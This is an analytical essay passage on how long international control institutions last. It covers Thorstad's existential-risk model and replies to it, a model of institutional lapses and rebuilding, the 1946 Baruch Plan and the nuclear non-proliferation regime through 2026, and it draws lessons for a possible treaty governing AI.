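The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak, and has worked out what follows without it. Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised the basic model, which Thorstad extended in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and again in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Each century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to

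v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a treaty halves the risk this century and has no effect afterwards. If the risk was 20 per cent, the treaty adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival. Survival is worth five centuries (this one and the expected four after it), so the treaty is worth half a century. If the risk was 2 per cent, the treaty adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the treaty is still worth half a century. When the risk is higher, the treaty reduces it by more, but the expected future is shorter, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

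Even a treaty that removed all risk for three centuries would be worth only as much as those three centuries. Thorstad accepts that international institutions might stand for several centuries, but doubts that any founded today "will stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence". On this view, making the present safer has the immense value some philosophers see in it only if risk later becomes very low and stays low.

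The time of perils hypothesis would supply that low risk, but only if the perils are short. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perils and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards, and that some action removes a tenth of this century's risk. Thorstad calculates that the action is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.1 if they last fifty. If the perils last two centuries but the later risk is 1 per cent a century, the action is worth 1.6 centuries.

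This criticism applies to claims of astronomical value, so an AI treaty may still be a good idea. Half a century of human existence is an enormous benefit by any ordinary standard, and Thorstad allows that benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some efforts to reduce risk.

Thorstad also examines reasons to expect risk to fall, one of which is that humanity may become more unified. He replies that large countries already contain a good share of the world's people, so uniting them would make safety at most about twenty times as important to whoever governs. This reply overlooks the coordination problem, since governments can care a great deal about survival and still race. Ending the race might cut the risk by more than a factor of twenty, or by much less, but we can't tell which from the size of countries' populations.

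Risk may also fall as societies get richer. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety, and under some conditions risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption when the main worry is technology, and that the result assumes resources are used optimally. The second objection is the bigger problem for anyone who hopes to do without treaties. Every country benefits from safety whoever pays for it, so each would rather leave the cost to others, and getting them all to pay requires the kind of cooperation that might not last.

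### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. Rendall (2024) considers it in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Some risks, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as people are exposed to them, while others come from a transition. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if humanity survives its arrival, the danger may not return. It may also prove impossible to build. A model with the same risk in every century exaggerates dangers of this kind.

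That is a good reply on behalf of humanity, but it is less reassuring for a treaty that forbids building superintelligence. Such a treaty postpones the transition, and somebody could break it in any year. While the ban lasts, people continually face a danger they might otherwise have faced only once. The ban is worth having if people use the time to make the transition safer.

Rendall also argues that uncertainty about the hazard rate makes long survival more likely than a single estimate suggests. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. If the annual risk were the average of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, humanity would have a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. But if each figure has an even chance of being right,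 the chance of survival is about 18 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the lower figure is right. Likewise, someone unsure whether a treaty is fragile or robust would underestimate its chance of lasting if they used the average hazard rate.

Perhaps the strongest reply is that the time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. Rendall would put the probability that something secures humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, at 5 or 10 per cent. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent a century, Thorstad's figure for the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk is 160 centuries. A 5 per cent chance that this picture is right makes the effort worth about eight centuries, and a 0.5 per cent chance makes it worth a little under one. When a commenter asked why the probability should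 be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, Rendall called it a subjective judgement. Doubts about the hypothesis therefore aren't enough to dismiss it, but the value of the effort depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. The reply also gives no reason to think that any particular institution will last.

### Lapses and rebuilding

An institution can fail without a catastrophe following, so lasting protection may be possible even without the very low failure rates that the survival table seems to require. A lapse is a period when an institution has stopped working and nothing has yet replaced it. If states build a replacement before anyone causes a catastrophe, the world is safe again, and a series of institutions may protect it for much longer than any one of them lasts.

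A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much difference this could make. The institution fails at rate f. During a lapse, states rebuild it at rate g and catastrophe strikes at rate c. The institution therefore works for 1/f years on average, and a lapse lasts 1/(g + c) years. A fraction c/(g + c) of lapses end in catastrophe, so the world goes through (g + c)/c lapses on average, including the fatal one. Multiplying this number by the average length of one working period and one lapse gives the expected time to catastrophe:

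(g + c)/(cf) + 1/c.

If f and c are both 1 per cent a year and g is 20 per cent, one lapse in 21 is fatal, and the expected time is 2,200 years. The last column of the table adds a safeguard that has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year and permanently ends the danger.

| f (failure) | g (rebuilding) | c (catastrophe in a lapse) | Expected time to catastrophe, with no safeguard | Chance of catastrophe before a safeguard arrives |
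|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 200 years | 25% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 400 years | 17% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 2,200 years | 4% |
| 1% | 20% | 20% | 205 years | 32% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 20% | 2,005 years | 5% |

Catastrophe could come well before the 2,200-year average. Without a safeguard, the chance of it is about 4 per cent in the first century and 36 per cent in the first thousand years. Still, a single institution with the same failure rate would do far worse, with almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

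States gain more from making an institution hard to destroy than from making it easy to rebuild when lapses are deadly. When c is 1 per cent and g is 20 per cent, the choice hardly matters, since halving the failure rate raises the expected time to 4,300 years and doubling the speed of rebuilding raises it to 4,200. When c is 20 per cent, halving the failure rate gives 405 years, while doubling the speed of rebuilding gives only 305.

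The model assumes that the rates never change, that each replacement is as good as the original, and that no catastrophe happens while an institution is working. The last assumption is very optimistic. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each working year would reduce the 2,200 years to about 710.

The model also treats every lapse alike, although institutions may well fail when relations between states are at their worst, which is when rebuilding is slowest and the temptation to race is strongest. If one lapse in ten is of this kind, with g at 2 per cent and c at 20 per cent, the expected time falls from 2,200 years to about 780. Erosion can do similar damage, since governments will not start rebuilding an institution they believe is still working. In other respects the model may be too pessimistic, because it excludes recovery after a catastrophe. Rendall points out that even a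 nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

Data on organisations founded since 1815 can give a rough idea of f, but g is harder to estimate. Greaves and colleagues ask whether great efforts by one generation set a precedent for the next or lead it to do less. A long period of success could slow rebuilding if people who have grown up in safety no longer see what the institution was for.

For AI, c would depend heavily on how close states stay to the forbidden technology while the treaty holds. If they keep large computing centres running and continue to improve their algorithms, one of them might be able to build a dangerous system within months of the treaty's collapse. If catastrophe took a year on average after a lapse began, with f at 1 per cent and g at 20 per cent, the expected time to catastrophe would be 121 years, only 21 years longer than the first institution is expected to last.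 A treaty that also required states to dismantle equipment would lower c, giving them more time to restore cooperation after a collapse. But algorithms are much harder to dismantle than computing centres, so c could keep rising for decades even if every state complied.

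## The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments once tried to establish strong international control over a devastating weapon before rivals had it. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. In between, United Nations members negotiated over a plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority.

On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to remove atomic weapons from national armaments, with safeguards to protect states that complied (United Nations, 1946). The work was to proceed in separate stages, each building confidence for the next, but the resolution did not specify what had to come first.

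### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

Five consultants to the US State Department produced the first detailed design in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

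The consultants first tried to make inspection work, but concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. Producing fuel for a power station and explosive for a bomb involves the same steps until a late stage, so an inspector who found a plant would still have to guess what its owner intended. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. Able scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, so they could not look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

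The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. States could carry out safer activities, such as running research reactors and some power stations, under licence. Any separation plant in national hands would be illegal whatever its purpose, so its existence alone would be a danger signal. This was a very clear focal rule, and it was possible because nuclear energy depended on one raw material, uranium.

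The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they were in, and the consultants thought a UN guard would be little more than a token, so they wanted to spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have similar plants on theirs.

The design also relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse this. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI and other technologies. It calls denaturing highly speculative and concludes that history has not supported the idea.

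### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority but made two important changes.

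Baruch wanted punishment for violators to be as certain and immediate as possible, but under the UN Charter any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto it. He therefore demanded that no state be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

The second was the order of events. Acheson's committee had deliberately left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only once the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Meanwhile, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what resources the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process, having given up very little.

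### From June to December

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a proposal to ban atomic weapons, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). States would ban the bomb first and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm before anyone knew whether control worked.

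The next dispute was over inspection. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a dispatch of 31 July, Gromyko told a closed committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records that the Dutch delegate had already answered the proposal for a simple ban by listing earlier bans that had failed, including the ban on poisoning wells.

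The Soviet Union then moved towards accepting inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's archive that show why. On 12 October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 29 October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, but on 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies under the Security Council. He remarked that inspection of atomic energy would be permanent, unlike inspection of ordinary arms reductions. So both sides at least talked about control without an end date. The Soviet concession may have been tactical, since Stalin was running a crash programme to build a bomb throughout.

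On 5 December Baruch submitted the text he wanted in the Commission's report. Gromyko sent it to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). Baruch's text called for a treaty that would ban making, possessing or using atomic weapons, set up the Authority, and bring control into effect in stages. The permanent members would agree not to use the veto to protect a violator.

The Commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, a dispatch written that day for the *New York Herald Tribune*, lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The vote took place in the Commission, not in the Security Council as Zaidi and Dafoe state. The report then went to the Council, where the Soviet Union could block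 it. Talks dragged on until 1948, when the United Nations General Assembly expressed "deep concern" at the impasse. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952.

### Why the plan failed

It is hard to believe that the veto was the only obstacle to agreement, though it is the obvious one. Gromyko had by then accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, and Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. But several Americans, including Acheson, thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and no vote could force them to. Still, Baruch had made so much of the veto in public that he had little room to give way.

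OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, says the Soviet Union also abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, but Baruch's December text did prohibit it. The real Soviet complaint was about when the ban would take effect, and it was a reasonable one. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, said that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. These terms explain very well why Stalin would reject Baruch's plan, but they do not show that he would have accepted a fairer one.

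The Soviet bomb project suggests that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He had begun the project in earnest in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have stopped, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his own bomb. A recollection that old is weak evidence, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time. His scientists were still struggling with their first experimental reactor in 1946, so his commitment to the project mattered more than its progress.

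Mistrust made all of this worse. The two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Romania and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spying added to the mistrust. Zaidi and Dafoe also identify a problem that friendlier diplomacy would not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown the American air force where to bomb, and Moscow would have tolerated only inspections too limited to reassure anyone.

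Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They find that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union was largely doing the same. They think agreement would have needed a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been militarily equal. Their account seems right, though they acknowledge that this is one case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

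Later writers on AI have drawn simpler lessons. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls what they give up in arms control "largely symbolic". The loss would have been more than symbolic in 1946, when the Soviet Union would have been revealing its mines and laboratories to the only country with atomic bombs. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Later nuclear treaties give this some support, but they were easier to agree partly because they let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. A partial agreement on AI that exempted the leading developers would leave out the most dangerous work.

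### What the case shows about acting early

The failure of the Baruch Plan is evidence against the hope that an early start is enough. Governments began work on international control within months of the first use of the atomic bomb, when photographs of two ruined cities had shown the danger, and still failed. This does not refute Bostrom's argument that waiting may leave too little time.

It is also doubtful whether starting in 1946 left enough time, even if negotiations had gone fairly smoothly. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, before there was a bomb, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on control. Baruch presented his plan 38 months before the first Soviet test. Governments still had to negotiate and ratify the treaty, and the consultants expected the Authority to need "a period of years" after that to become fully effective.

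Most officials in Washington did not feel that urgency because they expected the American atomic monopoly to last. Barnard and his colleagues thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and one American war plan was based on the assumption that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Two senior science advisers had been more accurate in September 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years. People who wait for a threat to come closer may badly misjudge how long they have.

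The case also shows a drawback of acting early that is missing from the timing argument. In 1946 only one side had the weapon, so any sequence of steps favoured one side or the other. The Americans would have given up an advantage, and the Soviets would have agreed to stay behind until the last stage. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal powers could have found a symmetrical bargain more easily. The best time to negotiate may therefore be before anyone has a clear lead, and the next best may be after the lead has gone, even though the danger is greater by then. For AI, this is a reason to start before one country pulls far ahead, which is a more specific aim than starting soon.

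The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not make the United States dominant enough to impose control by itself, as Bostrom's superpower would. Several generals wanted to impose control by force, and even Bertrand Russell, usually thought of as a pacifist, called for threatening war. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where most of the targets were.

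Controlling nuclear weapons was in some ways an easier problem than controlling AI. Governments ran the nuclear projects, the raw material was scarce, and everyone already accepted that the bomb was dangerous. Private companies develop most AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that there is no obvious limit to its strategic value, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack. But they also judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than Truman and Stalin did.

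### Would it have lasted?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that even if Stalin had signed, the agreement might have broken down quickly, because monitoring was difficult and a change in foreign relations or domestic politics could have led either country to leave. Their view is reasonable, since the Berlin blockade and the Korean War both began within four years of the vote.

The plan depended on early warning for its security. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would have made a violation easy to see, but by putting plants in many countries, it would also have brought each of them within about a year of a bomb.

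If a state seized the plants on its soil, the others were supposed to respond together or take over the plants on theirs. If every state needed 12 months to build a bomb, the violator would gain nothing. But if it had prepared and needed only six, it would be the only nuclear power for half a year unless the others went to war first. Baruch took comfort in the thought that nobody would start a war with a single bomb, but this would have been less reassuring after 1952, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb.

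Over a long period, some country would probably have tried to seize the plants on its territory. If ten countries hosted plants and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing them in any year, the chance of at least one seizure in 50 years would be about 92 per cent. Even with an annual chance of 0.1 per cent, it would be about 39 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that deterrence would eventually have failed and the plan would have had to survive a seizure.

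The consultants wanted any country, and the United States in particular, to be relatively secure if the system collapsed, and spreading the plants among countries served that purpose. But it also meant that several countries could build nuclear weapons within a year or so of a collapse, leaving little time to rebuild the agreement. Dismantling the plants would have given more warning, but states would have had to give up most of the nuclear power they hoped for. An international body that ran AI computing centres in several member states would face much the same choice.

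Still, a year's warning would have been much better than what actually happened. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, many of them ready for use. A plan that lasted only 20 years might have been well worth having, though it would not have provided the permanent control both sides talked about.

Technology would have weakened the plan over time even without a seizure. Denaturing was unreliable, so every licensed power station would have held material closer to bomb fuel than the consultants believed, and the number of stations would have grown. The consultants foresaw such changes, and wanted the Authority to do its own research on explosives so that it would be the first to know when something safe had become dangerous. This was sensible for an institution meant to last, but the Authority would then have had to take activities back from countries that had built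 industries on them. Barnard and colleagues asked how it could do this, but said only that they believed such difficulties were manageable.

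## The nuclear non-proliferation regime, 1970 to 2026

States eventually agreed on permanent nuclear rules, though these were much weaker than those in the 1946 plan. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, leaves reactors and enrichment plants under national control and lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. It is still the closest states have come to making security cooperation permanent by law.

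The treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they, or the Soviet Union in Russia's case, exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In return, these members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

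### How a 25-year treaty became permanent

The 1967 American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to bind themselves permanently to a treaty that let other countries keep nuclear weapons, so the negotiators settled on a first term of 25 years. A majority of the parties would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods.

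That conference met in New York in April and May 1995. Canada collected more than 100 sponsors for indefinite extension, which was already a majority, so opponents could see that they would lose a vote. The parties made the treaty permanent without holding one. To bring the doubters along, they adopted other decisions at the same time:

- The parties would complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by the end of 1996.
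- They would start negotiations at once on a ban on producing material for bombs.
- The nuclear-weapon states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals.
- Reviews every five years would become more thorough.
- A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This was the price of Arab support, since Israel was outside the treaty.

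Indefinite extension removed a foreseeable end-point, where cooperation in a repeated game tends to unravel. But it also took away the best bargaining tool of the states without nuclear weapons. Until 1995 they could threaten to withhold a long extension if the five nuclear-weapon states did not disarm. Since then they have had no comparable date on which to press for disarmament.

### Withdrawal on three months' notice

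The Non-Proliferation Treaty is permanent, but any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but nobody can overrule its decision.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would withdraw. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it had to wait only the one remaining day. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The other parties have never settled whether it legally left, and the count of 191 parties still includes it.

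A country can learn to handle nuclear material as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then withdraw when it is nearly ready to build a weapon. The treaty requires three months' notice, which gives other governments time to protest but little time to take other action.

In almost 57 years, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. If withdrawals continued at that rate, the chance of a century without another would be about 17 per cent, though one event is a very poor basis for an estimate. The treaty survived the first withdrawal and would probably survive a second, because the rules would still be valuable to everyone else with one more small nuclear power. A ban on a technology that gave its first user a permanent advantage could not survive a defection so easily.

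### Undeclared activity, and the repair after Iraq

Each state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the state's records against measurements, seals and cameras. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors are normally supposed to check such uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In terms of Fearon's model, the aim is to keep the detection lag shorter than the time a state needs to turn the material into a weapon.

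An audit of declared material cannot detect material that a state leaves undeclared. Iraq had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at the same centre.

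The first repair came in 1992, when the IAEA's board asked for earlier notice of new plants. A state now has to send design information as soon as it decides to build, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The larger repair was the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it also declare their uranium mines, nuclear fuel research and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit undeclared places in those states at short notice and take environmental samples.

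This is the best evidence that a permanent institution can learn. But the parties discovered the fault only because of a war, and then took six years to agree on the main remedy. The protocol is also voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, but the states that cause the most concern can refuse it or stop applying it. Iran, for example, signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped provisionally applying it in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also stopped giving early notice of new plants that month. Without the protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that a country has no secret nuclear activities.

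### States that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against selling reactors and fuel to countries without full inspections. The exemption made sense as a way to improve relations with India, and it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. But it gave India one of the main benefits of treaty membership without requiring it to give up its bombs, and other governments could see that they might get the same if they held out long enough.

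Four states, however, have given up nuclear weapons and joined the treaty. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined in 1993 and 1994, while they still had Soviet weapons on their soil, and had given up the last of them by the end of 1996. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, which may discourage other states from making the same choice.

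### Unmet promises of disarmament

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. The reduction owes more to the end of the Cold War and to deals between Washington and Moscow than to the NPT, and it has largely stalled.

States have kept the specific promises of 1995 less well. Governments finished the text of the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. There is still no treaty on material for bombs and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East. A separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright has been in force since 2021, and many states without nuclear weapons have joined it, but no nuclear-armed state has.

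So far, resentment over disarmament has not led any state to leave the NPT. It seems to erode the treaty slowly, by making members less willing to accept further duties such as the Additional Protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states in May 2026 that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

### Attacks on inspected sites, and the position of Iran

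Israel bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq in 1981, after which Iraq's secret nuclear programme grew much larger. The attacks on Iran since 2025 have damaged the inspection system far more than that bombing did.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

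In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, as the head of the IAEA (2025) told its board, but on 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station.

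The most worrying gap concerns Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025 includes 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, containing up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. It would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. In November 2026, four Western governments told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Inspectors have missed about 17 monthly checks in a row. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attack. They had planned to visit on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

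In a September 2026 statement, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them, because war has made safe access impossible (Najafi, 2026). The law of treaties excuses states in some cases of impossibility or a fundamental change of circumstances. The IAEA replies that states may never suspend safeguards.

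Iran has a fair point about the bombed sites while attacks continue, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors first. The argument is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks left undamaged. The IAEA also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter a tunnel. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blames the alleged non-compliance on the attacks. The ministry ignores the fact that the board made its original finding before the attacks.

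The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes how the board put this off at successive meetings to give Iran more time. The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the report and both have vetoes. When the board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council went on to impose sanctions. The rules have barely changed since then, but the great powers no longer agree on enforcing them.

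Iran has not left the treaty. In September 2026, lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), one member of parliament's national security committee said that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal, and added that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. In mid-November the foreign ministry promised to honour the treaty for as long as Iran remained a party, which does not rule out withdrawal.

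Other governments may conclude from this history that nuclear weapons protect a country better than inspections do. Two nuclear-armed states twice attacked Iran, which had inspected plants and no bomb, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it left the treaty and built weapons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because North Korea could devastate Seoul with artillery long before it had a bomb. But inspections are supposed to make a country safer by reassuring its rivals. If states come to believe that inspections mainly help an enemy choose targets, as Soviet leaders had reason to fear in 1946, fewer will accept more than the minimum.

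### The Review Conference of 2026

The parties held their eleventh review in New York in April and May 2026. After four weeks and four drafts, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the last draft to a decision.

The final obstacle to agreement at the 2026 review conference was a line stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities had been removed. The 2015 conference had failed over the proposed Middle East zone, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was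 the first time three conferences in a row had ended without agreement.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. That advice might have saved the 2026 document, but the document was already thin, because the parties had come close to agreement partly by leaving out what they disagreed about. According to the United Nations' account, by the fourth draft negotiators had removed references to North Korea. They had also removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states that were expanding their arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

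A failed review does not change the parties' legal obligations, as Nakamitsu reminded them. But the parties have no other regular occasion to agree on repairs like those they made after Iraq, and the next review is not until 2031.

### The bilateral treaties that ended

Washington and Moscow also made nuclear treaties with each other, and the last important one ended in February 2026.

| Treaty | What it limited | In force | Agreed duration | How it ended |
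|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | October 1972 to June 2002 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew on six months' notice |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which it banned | June 1988 to August 2019 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
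| New START | Deployed long-range warheads, to 1,550 on each side | February 2011 to February 2026 | Ten years, plus one extension of five | It expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |

Two of the three, like the NPT, had unlimited terms on paper, but each lasted about 30 years. An unlimited term therefore cannot explain why the NPT has lasted.

One difference is the number of parties, since a two-party treaty ends when either party leaves. The parties to the ABM and INF treaties also left much more readily, withdrawing twice in about 120 country-years of membership, or once every 60. The NPT has had one withdrawal in roughly 9,000 country-years. Most of those years belong to countries that never wanted a bomb, so the comparison greatly overstates the NPT's advantage. But it suggests that an agreement among a few powerful rivals is likely to have a lifespan closer to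 that of the bilateral treaties.

Countries outside the bilateral treaties also weakened them. The ABM Treaty restricted the defences the United States wanted against countries such as North Korea, which the treaty did not bind. China built large numbers of the missiles that the INF Treaty denied to the United States and Russia. New START eroded when the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. They never resumed, so neither side could inspect the other's missiles for almost six of the treaty's 15 years.

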